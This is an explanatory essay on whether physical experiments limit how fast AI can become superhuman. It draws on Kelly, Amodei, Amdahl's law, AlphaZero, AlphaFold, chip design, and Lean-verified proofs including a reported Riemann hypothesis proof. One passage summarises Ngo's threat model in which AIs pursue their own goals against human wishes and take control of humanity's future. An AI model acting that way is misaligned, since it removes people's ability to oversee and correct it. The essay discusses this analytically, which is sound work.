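# Domains where AI capability is not bottlenecked by physical experiment

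## The objection that AI needs experiments, and the reply from computational domains

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) whose abilities greatly exceed those of people. Whether it is possible, and how quickly it could change the world, depends partly on how knowledge is acquired. According to the ceiling objection, the need for empirical data and experiments limits how far or how fast AI can exceed humans, however intelligent it is, because knowledge comes from experiments in the physical world, which nobody can speed up. One reply is that, although much of this is true of biology and physics, experiments in some other fields are themselves computations. These fields include mathematics, software engineering and AI research, and in them AI might become superhuman as fast as computers can run the experiments.

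### Kelly on thinking and calendar time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, set out the objection in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. Kelly was criticizing the idea of the Singularity, in which a smarter-than-human AI designs a still smarter one, and the process repeats until machines have quickly solved every technical problem. He quotes a scenario in which a new AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves the folding problem for artificial proteins in a few hours more, emails orders to laboratories that make peptides, and two days later receives by courier proteins that assemble themselves into a nanomachine. Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He argues that the scenario confuses intelligence with work, and he uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that thinking hard enough is all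 it takes to solve a problem.

Part of his argument is that the scientific literature does not contain enough data to answer some questions. No intelligence could read all of it and deduce how cells age, or how telomeres (the caps on the ends of chromosomes) fall off. Nor could it study every past fission experiment and come up with a working fusion reactor in a day. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

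Kelly also argues that experiments on living things take days, months or years, which he calls calendar time, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. He thinks simulation doesn't avoid this delay. A computer model of a cell may run very fast, but researchers still have to check it against experiments on real cells, which are as slow as before.

Kelly concedes that he sees nothing in the universe or in human minds that would prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one. He expects such a machine to speed up science and to ask questions no human would ask, but he disputes that the progress would be instant.

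### An early reply: experiments can go faster

The essay *Think Twice* (2013) responds to both parts of Kelly's argument. On information, it gives cases in which people had what they needed but missed the conclusion. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet the first historic flight came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but no one saw a cell through one until the seventeenth century. On this view, a better reasoner would have reached the same conclusions with less information.

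The same essay cites an experiment in which half of the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the respondents already knew Napoleon's face and only needed the 168 bits to pick it out from the many faces they remembered. It does suggest that the amount of new data a discovery takes depends on how much the discoverer already knows.

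*Think Twice* proposes that an AI could save time by running experiments faster, using smaller quantities of matter, running many experiments in parallel, and choosing better ones. Running them in parallel is the most concrete of these proposals, since one automated system for screening chemicals performs 1,536 experiments at once, with 23 nanolitres of each compound. Choosing better experiments might matter more, if a higher intelligence could learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. The essay also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within six years, although cells and metals behaved no differently than before. Once experiments have confirmed part of a model, an AI can simulate that part far faster than real time without returning to the laboratory for it.

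This loosens Kelly's limit without removing it. Parallel machines save time when experiments are independent, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. *Think Twice* imagines minds that run ten million times faster than human ones. Such a mind would wait some 27,000 subjective years for a cell culture that takes one day to grow. Faster thinking makes waiting a larger share of the total time, which is close to Kelly's point.

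### Amodei on what intelligence cannot replace

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put a more measured version of the objection in economic terms in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The marginal return to an input is what one more unit of it adds to output while the other inputs stay the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, because other factors complement it and limit output once it is plentiful.

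His list has five such factors. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and even existing software take time to respond, and many experiments have to be run in sequence. Second, data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so if an error doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten days. The fourth factor is human constraints, such as laws, habits and clinical-trial rules. The fifth is physical laws, which set limits such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

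When research needs both thinking and experiments, the time spent on experiments limits how much AI can speed it up. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and researchers spend four of those years thinking and six waiting for experiments. Unlimited intelligence would eliminate only the four years of thinking, making development at most about 1.7 times as fast, unless it also reduced the waiting.

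Amodei believes it would. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could multiply the rate of such discoveries by ten or more. His example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene-editing tool. Some of those years went on laboratory work to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria, which weakens the example. He also cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes into which proteins fold, which is the problem the AI solves in the scenario Kelly mocked. Amodei can point to how much AlphaFold got out of its data, but Kelly can reply that laboratories had spent decades measuring the protein structures it learned from.

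Amodei rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of the other factors limiting progress over time, for instance by inventing in vitro tests that replace tests on live animals, and he thinks 5 to 10 years of powerful AI could be enough to defeat most diseases. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of this but predicts slower progress, arguing that human imperfections, institutions and laws constrain progress more than Amodei allows.

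### Why the objection matters for AI risk

In *AGI safety from first principles* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo sets out a well-known argument that AI could be dangerous, which he calls the second species argument. Its first premise is that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, by which Ngo means much better "at using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world". The later premises are that these AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own, that these goals will by default conflict with what people want, and that the AIs will gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. Ngo is more confident of the first premise than of any other, and accepts the later ones only if the earlier ones are true.

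A ceiling on AI's ability would defeat the first premise of this argument. A limit on speed would leave that premise intact but weaken the last one, because Ngo argues that the loss of control depends partly on how fast AI develops. The first premise also sets a demanding standard. An AI that outdid every mathematician at proofs but was good at nothing else would not meet it.

### Three versions of the objection

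People who raise the ceiling objection do not all mean the same thing by it. There are at least three claims:

- (a) AI cannot greatly exceed humans in any field.
- (b) AI cannot quickly gain superhuman knowledge of the physical world.
- (c) AI cannot gain decisive power without slow physical work.

Version (a) is about the level of capability AI can reach. "Field" has to mean something like a branch of research or engineering, because chess programs beat every human champion and nobody in this dispute thinks that settles the question. Version (b) is about speed, and it could be true even if AI ends up far beyond human science after enough decades of laboratory work. Version (c) is about turning knowledge into power. An AI might know exactly how to build a chip factory and still have to wait for construction to finish.

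The psychologist Steven Pinker comes closest to (a). In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each with knowledge of its own domain, rather than a single quantity that could grow without bound. He therefore considers it nonsensical to ask when AI will exceed human-level intelligence. He also holds (b), arguing that a real system has to learn about objects and people one domain at a time, at the pace at which events unfold. And he holds a form of (c), since without human cooperation a superintelligent AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", unable to build the processors, power supply and robots it would need.

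Kelly asserts (b) and leans towards (c) when he writes that an intelligence without experiments and prototypes can have thoughts but no results. He does not hold (a), which is the claim that a machine-proved theorem would answer.

In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), the astrophysicist Adam Frank restated (b) after AI's mathematical successes that year. By then OpenAI had released more than 300 mathematical results from its machines, along with the solution of a long-standing problem about the equations of fluid flow. Frank praises this achievement without reservation. But he argues that mathematics, like chess, works entirely by formal rules, so machines that are good at applying such rules were always going to master it. The rest of science, he says, deals with the physical world, where AI can help design an experiment but cannot anticipate what a clever new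 one will find. He adds that mountains, planets and societies do not follow from axioms either, and that scientists have to encounter such things before they can ask questions about them.

Different evidence would count against each claim. A single branch of research in which AI far outperformed people would refute (a) but would not affect (b) or (c).

### The reply in five premises

Kelly's examples (ageing, fusion, colliders) all come from the physical world. Yet when he describes the Singularity, he includes making smarter machines among the problems an AI would have to solve, and he never says which slow experiments that problem requires. Pinker similarly counts mathematical and logical truths as things people can know, but his account of how people gain knowledge, by testing explanations against reality, fits laboratory work much better than proof. He also remarks that AI has succeeded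 only where, among other conditions, the measure of success is immediate and precise and the environment does not change. He meant this as a limitation, but according to the reply, these conditions also describe the domains where AI can go furthest.

The reply has five premises:

1. In some domains, people test ideas by computation.
2. AI can become superhuman in those domains at a pace that computing sets.
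3. AI research is one of those domains.
4. Progress in AI research feeds back into faster progress.
5. The resulting skill either carries over to other domains or matters on its own.

A computational domain here is a field in which the tests that decide whether an idea works are computations, as when a program checks a proof line by line. Premise 1 removes the usual support for (a). If testing an idea doesn't require growing cells or running a collider, the slowness of those experiments cannot be what holds AI back. AI could still be held back if the problems are too hard for any mind, or if the computed test misses what people care about, so premise 2 is a separate claim. Together the two premises contradict (a). Neither is about the physical world, so a defender of (b) or (c) can accept both, and Frank nearly does so for mathematics.

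Premise 3 focuses on the computational domain of AI development because a better method of building AI, unlike a better method in topology, might improve AI's work in many fields at once. The premise therefore strengthens the case against (a). It also bears indirectly on (b), since laboratory experiments would take as long as before, but the AI that designed them could have improved without waiting for any.

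Premise 4 is about speed, so it bears mainly on (b), and only on part of the delay there. In the ten-year drug example, a smarter AI would shorten the four years of thinking, but it would shorten the six years of waiting only if it found a way to use fewer or quicker experiments. Some critics of this premise accept much of what comes before it. The futurist Ramez Naam thinks narrow superintelligence already exists, but calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Amodei thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because factors other than intelligence will come to limit what it can do.

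Premise 5 offers two routes, each against a different version of the objection. If skill carries over, an AI trained on proofs and programs would also be a better biologist, which counts against (b). Frank denies that skill carries over to the physical sciences, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, talking with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), argues that AI will often have to learn inside real organisations doing real tasks. If computational skill matters on its own, an AI could have large effects without first mastering biology or building a factory, which counts against (c). This second route does not require the first. It does not strictly require premise 4 either, since skill that built up slowly could matter just as much.

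## What it means for an experiment to run inside a computer

The first premise of the reply is that in some domains people test ideas by computation. The definition of such a test must exclude a computer model of a cell because, as Kelly pointed out, somebody still has to check the model against real cells. A looser definition would cover most of science, since biologists model cells on computers and engineers model reactors.

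### Computing on an object and simulating one

Here, a computational experiment means a test of something made of information, such as a proof, a program or a trained neural network, in which a computation on that thing settles whether it works. For example, a programmer can find out whether a new program sorts a particular list of a million names by running it and checking the order of the output. Because the computer runs the program itself, the programmer doesn't need to check how accurately a model represents it.

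The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works step by step through an approximate version of a mathematical model, usually a set of equations describing a real system. Engineers verify such a program by checking that its output comes close to the true solutions of the equations. They validate it by checking that the equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose, mainly by comparing the output with observations. A sorting program needs no validation, because it doesn't represent anything. A reactor model does need validation, and it can be no better than the measurements physicists have made on real reactors and materials.

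In practice the two checks overlap. The philosopher Eric Winsberg points out that modellers sometimes choose equations partly because they cancel out errors introduced by the step-by-step method. Such equations are not strictly correct, and only comparison with data can justify them. Simulation therefore depends more on physical evidence than it would if the two checks were separate.

Whether a computation is a simulation depends on the question as well as the code. An engineer might solve the equations of fluid flow to find out when a wing stalls, which is a question about air. A mathematician might solve the same equations to find out whether they allow infinite speeds, and a wind tunnel can't answer that because the question is about the equations themselves. A step-by-step solution is only approximate, so it can suggest an answer to the mathematician's question but can't prove it.

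Direct computation can also be noisy. A program can estimate π by scattering random points over a square and counting the share that falls inside the largest circle that fits in it. That share approaches π/4 as the number of points grows. With 10,000 points, the estimate of π is typically off by about 0.016, and with a million by about 0.0016. Some philosophers deny that this is a simulation, since it represents no outside system. By the definition above, it is a computational experiment, and more computing makes its result more accurate.

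The sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Klaus Troitzsch similarly wrote that in an experiment the researcher controls the actual object of interest, while in a simulation the researcher works on a model of it. A good objection, recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that real experiments often don't act on their target either. A drug trial in mice, for example, is an experiment whose target is people, and applying the result to them takes a further argument.

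If developers test a face-recognition program on 10,000 stored photographs, they learn exactly how it performs on those photographs. How well it performs at an airport will depend on how the airport's passengers and lighting differ from those in the photographs. Testing a program directly avoids the errors that a model of it could introduce, but the results may still not tell developers what they wanted to know.

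Simulation can still be a good method. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush argues that experiment is superior to simulation as a source of knowledge when other things are equal, but often they are not. A simulation of the solar system represents the planets' orbits better than any experiment could, because astronomers have already tested the underlying theory thoroughly against observations. This dependence on earlier observations is what matters for the ceiling objection.

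### Four properties that vary by degree

Tests that meet the definition still differ in how much an AI or a person can learn from them in a given time. This depends partly on feedback delay, the time between making an attempt and learning whether it worked. The delay may be a fraction of a second for a short program, or weeks for a large neural network that has to be trained before anyone can judge it. It also depends on the cost of each trial, which limits how many trials a research budget can pay for.

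The third is the accuracy of the verifier, the procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A verifier can be noisy, as in the estimate of π from random points. It can also reliably check something other than what people want. This mismatch is called the specification gap, and faster computers don't close it. A test suite that doesn't include an empty list will pass a sorting program that crashes on one, no matter how many times the suite runs.

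The fourth property is how many trials can run at once. As in the laboratory, running trials in parallel helps most when they are independent.

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei arrives at much the same properties by asking which tasks AI can learn. He starts from the fact that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve. According to a summary by the blogger NOTA6 (2026), *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, Wei argues that training an AI on a task gets easier in proportion to how verifiable the task is. A verifiable task, in this summary, has an objective answer and can be checked in seconds, many attempts at a time, with little noise and a graded score. The graded score is an addition to the four properties, and it matters because a learner whose attempts all fail cannot tell which came closest if the verifier only passes or fails each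 one.

Wei also observes that people can make a task more verifiable by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance, so a field's place on these scales can change. Checking an idea can also be harder than proposing it. A scientific hypothesis, for example, is easy to propose but may take years to test.

### Games learned by self-play

Chess and Go are the simplest cases. A position is information and the rules determine who has won, so both conditions hold and the specification gap is zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of a game and a neural network with random parameters. For any position, the network estimated the final result and assigned a probability to each possible move. A search procedure used these numbers to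 explore promising continuations and choose a move for each side. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its estimates moved closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to those from the search. The adjusted network then played the next games.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after 4 hours of training. It overtook Elmo, the champion program in shogi (Japanese chess), in under 2 hours. In Go, it took 8 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, the version of DeepMind's earlier program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Over its full training, it played 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. In 100-game matches afterwards, it lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. It also discovered the most common human chess openings without seeing a human game.

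The training times are short largely because the trials ran in parallel. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, at about 1,360 games a second for chess. A single chip working at the same rate would have needed about five years. The training times also leave out the years people spent inventing the method. AlphaZero shows that a system with a perfect verifier and enough hardware can go from random play to well beyond human level in less than a day, without any outside data. Few research fields have rules that define success completely, as chess does, so this result may not carry over to research.

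### Protein structures, learned from the laboratory

A program that predicts a protein's shape takes in a sequence of amino acids and outputs a set of coordinates, which are a claim about a physical molecule. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains that simulating the physics of folding had proved extremely difficult even for moderate-sized proteins, partly because it takes too much computation. AlphaFold instead learned from structures that laboratories had already measured, along with the sequences of related proteins.

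Measuring a single protein structure takes months to years of work. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive that supplied AlphaFold's training data, held more than 170,000 structures at the time, according to the review *Structural biology*. *Impact*, from the archive's American branch, RCSB PDB, assumes that reproducing a structure would cost $100,000 on average. At that rate, reproducing the structures available to AlphaFold would cost around $17 billion. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy guesses that they represent 100,000 years of doctoral students' work.

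AlphaFold's evaluation also depended on laboratory experiments. In the CASP14 assessment of 2020, entrants predicted protein structures that experimenters had recently solved but not yet released. AlphaFold's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

Jumper and colleagues used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these together with the laboratory data. This improved accuracy considerably without any new laboratory structures.

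Researchers still dispute how far such systems can generalise beyond their training data. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on a harder task, predicting how a protein binds a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug. They used 2,600 cases released after the programs' training cutoff. Accuracy fell as the cases became less similar to the training data, and the researchers conclude that the programs largely memorise how ligands sit in proteins. A newer program trained on over 25,000 more archive entries seemed no better on unfamiliar cases. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* reports similar evidence. When binding sites were altered so that a ligand should no longer fit, the programs often still placed it there.

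*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, however, reports that three programs put the ligand in the right part of the protein in 90 to 92% of 489 cases, compared with 80% for an older method. It also reports that the programs could accurately place ligands unlike those in their training data. All these cases involve a single, well-studied protein, so they are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

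Protein-structure prediction is therefore outside the definition, although the program runs on a computer. AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had already determined through slow physical experiments. A biologist can now get a structure in seconds instead of months if the prediction is reliable, but otherwise laboratory work is as slow as before.

### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting fails the definition for the same reason, but its feedback works differently. A ten-day forecast takes ten days to check. Developers can avoid that wait by testing a model against archived physical measurements of past weather. However, the archive grows only in real time, and because there is only one atmosphere, developers can't collect new data faster by running experiments in parallel.

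This matters most for weather more extreme than anything in the archive. Traditional forecasting models solve equations of atmospheric motion, which apply to record heat as much as to ordinary days, while AI models learn from a few decades of past weather. Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that leading AI models underestimated how often temperature and wind records were broken and by how much, which seemed to confirm that these models could not forecast weather more extreme than they had learned from.

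*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq et al., 2026) gives another explanation. The models in the earlier test each produced a single forecast, and training had rewarded them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a day is equally likely to reach 37 °C or 43 °C, the average is 40 °C, and a forecast of 40 °C will look too low whenever the temperature breaks a record. The team therefore tested four AI models that produce a range of forecasts with probabilities. For the heat and cold records of 2022, these models beat the leading physics-based system at almost every margin and lead time from two to ten days. For wind, their advantage shrank as records became more extreme and lead times longer.

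The evidence on tropical cyclones is also mixed. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a study in which a model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. But *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers 178 cyclones and finds that AI models in operational use improved forecasts in several respects. Learned models can evidently extrapolate somewhat beyond their records, and how far depends on what the records contain. Scoring the forecasts isn't purely computational either. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the older single-forecast models, the ranking could reverse depending on which reconstruction of past weather they treated as the truth.

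### Chips and persuasion

Chip design can be tested only partly inside a computer. The logic of a processor is information, so a computer can test directly whether it carries out instructions correctly. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that turned a 219-word list of requirements into a complete processor layout in 12 hours. The agent ran test programs on its design and on a reference simulator, compared the results, and traced each discrepancy to a fault. The design reached a clock rate of 1.48 gigahertz, short of the required 1.6, and performed roughly as well as an Intel laptop chip from 2011. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that the agent's successor took 80 hours to design an accelerator for running AI models.

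The clock rate, by contrast, is a prediction about the physical chip, because it came from software that models how signals travel through silicon. Someone has to manufacture the chip to find out how it behaves, and Krishna and colleagues put the price of sending one design to a factory at up to tens of millions of dollars. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an industry survey, only 5% of respondents reported that their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Problems with power and timing, where a simulation can differ from the silicon, contributed to these failures. But logic errors remained a major cause, and a sufficiently thorough computation could have caught them. Slow manufacture is therefore only part of the difficulty, since designers also cannot test every state of a complicated chip in advance.

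Persuasion experiments test information, but they need people to verify the results. An AI can write a thousand versions of an argument in a minute, but only readers can show which of them changes a mind. Measuring an immediate reaction takes minutes, and measuring a lasting change of opinion takes weeks. Readers' responses are also noisy, since people sometimes say they agree out of politeness. Persuasion experiments do run well in parallel, since a chatbot with a million users can run a million trials at once.

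Developers could replace the readers with a model that predicts how people react. Trials would then be quick and cheap, but the simulations would only be as good as the data on real people behind them. If an AI tries enough messages on the model to optimise its results, it will also tend to find ones that exploit the model's mistakes, and these may not persuade real people.

### The arithmetic of waiting

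A simple formula shows how much the physical part of a research cycle matters. Let the whole cycle take one unit of time, and let *w* be the share spent waiting on the world, for cells to grow or a factory to deliver. The rest of the cycle takes 1 − *w*. If AI does that part *k* times as fast, the cycle now takes *w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*)

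The waiting shares in the following table are illustrations, not measurements of any field.

| Share spent waiting (*w*) | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 | *k* without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

However large *k* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/*w*. The ten-year drug project discussed earlier includes six years of waiting, so *w* = 0.6 and the limit is about 1.7. The first row shows that even a small wait eventually matters. If waiting takes 1% of the cycle and everything else becomes 100 times as fast, waiting takes about half of the remaining time.

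Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. Duraisamy applies it to whole fields, using rough guesses. If AI can speed up 90% of the work in pure mathematics, the field can move at most 10 times as fast. For commercial aviation, where the guess is 30%, the limit is about 1.4 times as fast. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time in a biomedical project. Doing these 100 times as fast would then shorten the project by less than 5%. The other 95% includes breeding mice, recruiting patients, getting ethical approval, and waiting 12 to 18 months for a grant.

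The formula treats *w* as fixed, but Blekhman describes a company that changed it. Capable, a San Francisco start-up, announced a laboratory that goes from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman fairly argues that the time saved came from reorganising the laboratory, not from the AI. The example also shows that much of the waiting in biology comes from queues and paperwork rather than from how fast cells work.

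Two other assumptions can skew the estimated speed-up, the first downward and the second upward. The formula treats the number of cycles as fixed. If better-chosen experiments halve that number, the speed-up doubles, from 1.25 to 2.5 when *w* = 0.8 and *k* = 100. The formula also assumes that researchers stop thinking while they wait. If they already think while the cells grow, faster thinking saves less time than the table shows, and possibly none.

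A computational field does not necessarily have a small *w*. If a test takes an hour on a given machine, it still takes an hour when the AI thinks 100 times as fast. Unless someone also speeds up the test, that hour limits the cycle just as an hour in the laboratory would, so it counts toward *w* in the formula.

### The objection that computers are physical too

A critic can go further, because every computation is a physical event in a machine that occupies space, uses energy and takes time. On this view, an experiment inside a computer is also a physical experiment, and the distinction the reply depends on disappears.

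Philosophers of science have made related arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wendy Parker stresses the material side of simulation and argues that it puts simulation on a par with conventional experiments as a source of knowledge. Norton and Suppe held that simulations literally are experiments, but few real simulations meet the strict conditions they set. Ramón Alvarado regards a simulation as a scientific instrument. Alvarado and John Symons argue that trust in mathematics does not automatically extend to a machine that does mathematics. People rely on someone's arithmetic because of how often that person has been right, not just because the rules of arithmetic are sound, and trust in a computer must also rest on its track record.

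The objection is right about the four properties. Feedback delay, cost and the number of parallel trials all depend on hardware, and how tightly hardware limits AI research is an empirical question. A verifier's accuracy also depends partly on hardware, since a faulty memory chip can corrupt a result. The usual remedy is to rerun the computation on another machine.

Whether an experiment runs inside a computer depends on what it examines. If an old laptop and a new server both check the same proof correctly, they give the same result, but the server finishes sooner. Engineers can therefore switch to faster hardware without changing the experiment. A biologist studying how a cell ages cannot speed up the cell's chemistry in the same way, because that chemistry is the subject of the study and speeding it up would change the cell.

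Some questions about computing concern the hardware itself, such as how much electricity a program uses on a particular chip. To answer them, an engineer has to measure the chip, which is a physical experiment, though usually a quick and cheap one.

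## Mathematics, where a proof checker gives the verdict

Mathematics fits the definition of a computational domain well, because a proof is information and its validity depends only on the rules of logic. Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. Checking a long proof may take other mathematicians months. A computer can check it if someone first spells out every step, but writing out the steps used to be too laborious for most research. AI models can now do this work and also look for new proofs.

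### How Lean checks an attempt

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians. He uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean has checked and that new proofs can build on.

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof, with the symbol `:=` between them:

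```
theorem two_and_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The proof here is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. Lean works out both sides, gets the same number and accepts the proof.

Now suppose an AI model has to prove that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n* (0, 1, 2 and so on). It may try `rfl` again. Lean rejects this attempt, with an error message that the two sides don't reduce to the same expression. Lean defines *x* + *n* as the result of adding one to *x*, *n* times over, and it can't carry that out while *n* is unknown. The model might then try induction, which means proving the statement for zero and showing that if it holds for some number *k*, it also holds for *k* + 1:

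```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

For zero, `rfl` is enough. For *k* + 1, Lean shows the remaining goal, 0 + (*k* + 1) = *k* + 1, and an assumption the proof may use, 0 + *k* = *k*, named `ih`. The last line regroups the left side as (0 + *k*) + 1 and then replaces 0 + *k* with *k*, which makes the two sides identical. If the model had left that line unfinished, Lean would have reported the remaining goal, and the model could have worked on it next.

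Research proofs go through the same cycle many more times. The model writes code, Lean returns errors, and the model revises until Lean accepts the proof or the budget runs out. Models usually break a long proof into intermediate theorems, which Lean checks separately. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude translated the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean this way. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic says Claude's agents (copies of the model working on separate parts) posted each statement to a shared graph and attached a proof once Lean had accepted one.

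The kernel, a small program inside Lean, gives the verdict by checking every step against fixed logical rules. The result doesn't depend on how the model found the proof, so nobody has to trust the model. The feedback delay is a fraction of a second for a small theorem, but it grows with the size of the proof. When Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, tried to check the Fermat code, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

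### The same verdict as a training signal

Developers can also use Lean's verdicts to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. An attempt at a proof scores 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. In one common method, the model attempts the same theorem several times, and training compares each score with the average. If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

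If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a large supply of statements that the model can prove sometimes but not always. In chess, a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of the right strength, but in mathematics somebody has to produce the statements. Models can do much of this themselves, by translating textbook problems into Lean or by making easier and harder versions of a theorem.

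Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof with an algorithm based on AlphaZero's, using results from the proof checker Lean as feedback. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Two years later, AI models were settling questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

### The Riemann hypothesis

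Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. If true, the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for estimating this number is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

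In August 2026 Claude tried to solve the problem and failed, though Anthropic reports that Claude found a new related result in the attempt. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis, along with a generalised version that covers primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Few people expected this so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

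Alpöge released no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a further check at the University of Waterloo, in which an independent checker went through all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on and found no errors.

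Alpöge did much more than type in the question. Borretti's *Re* (2026) quotes him as writing that, as a student, he secretly planned to attack the problem decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. The work with Claude starts from a method Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogous result about curves over finite number systems. The method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a nonzero polynomial of degree *d* that has every solution as a root repeated at least *m* times. Such a polynomial has at most *d* roots, counting repeats, so the equation has at most *d*/*m* solutions.

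Repeated roots have no obvious counterpart among the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge steered the work towards two ideas that combined well in a simplified setting, and then towards the part of the real problem that resembled that setting. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated roots with a long chain of theta lifts, an operation from another part of number theory. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

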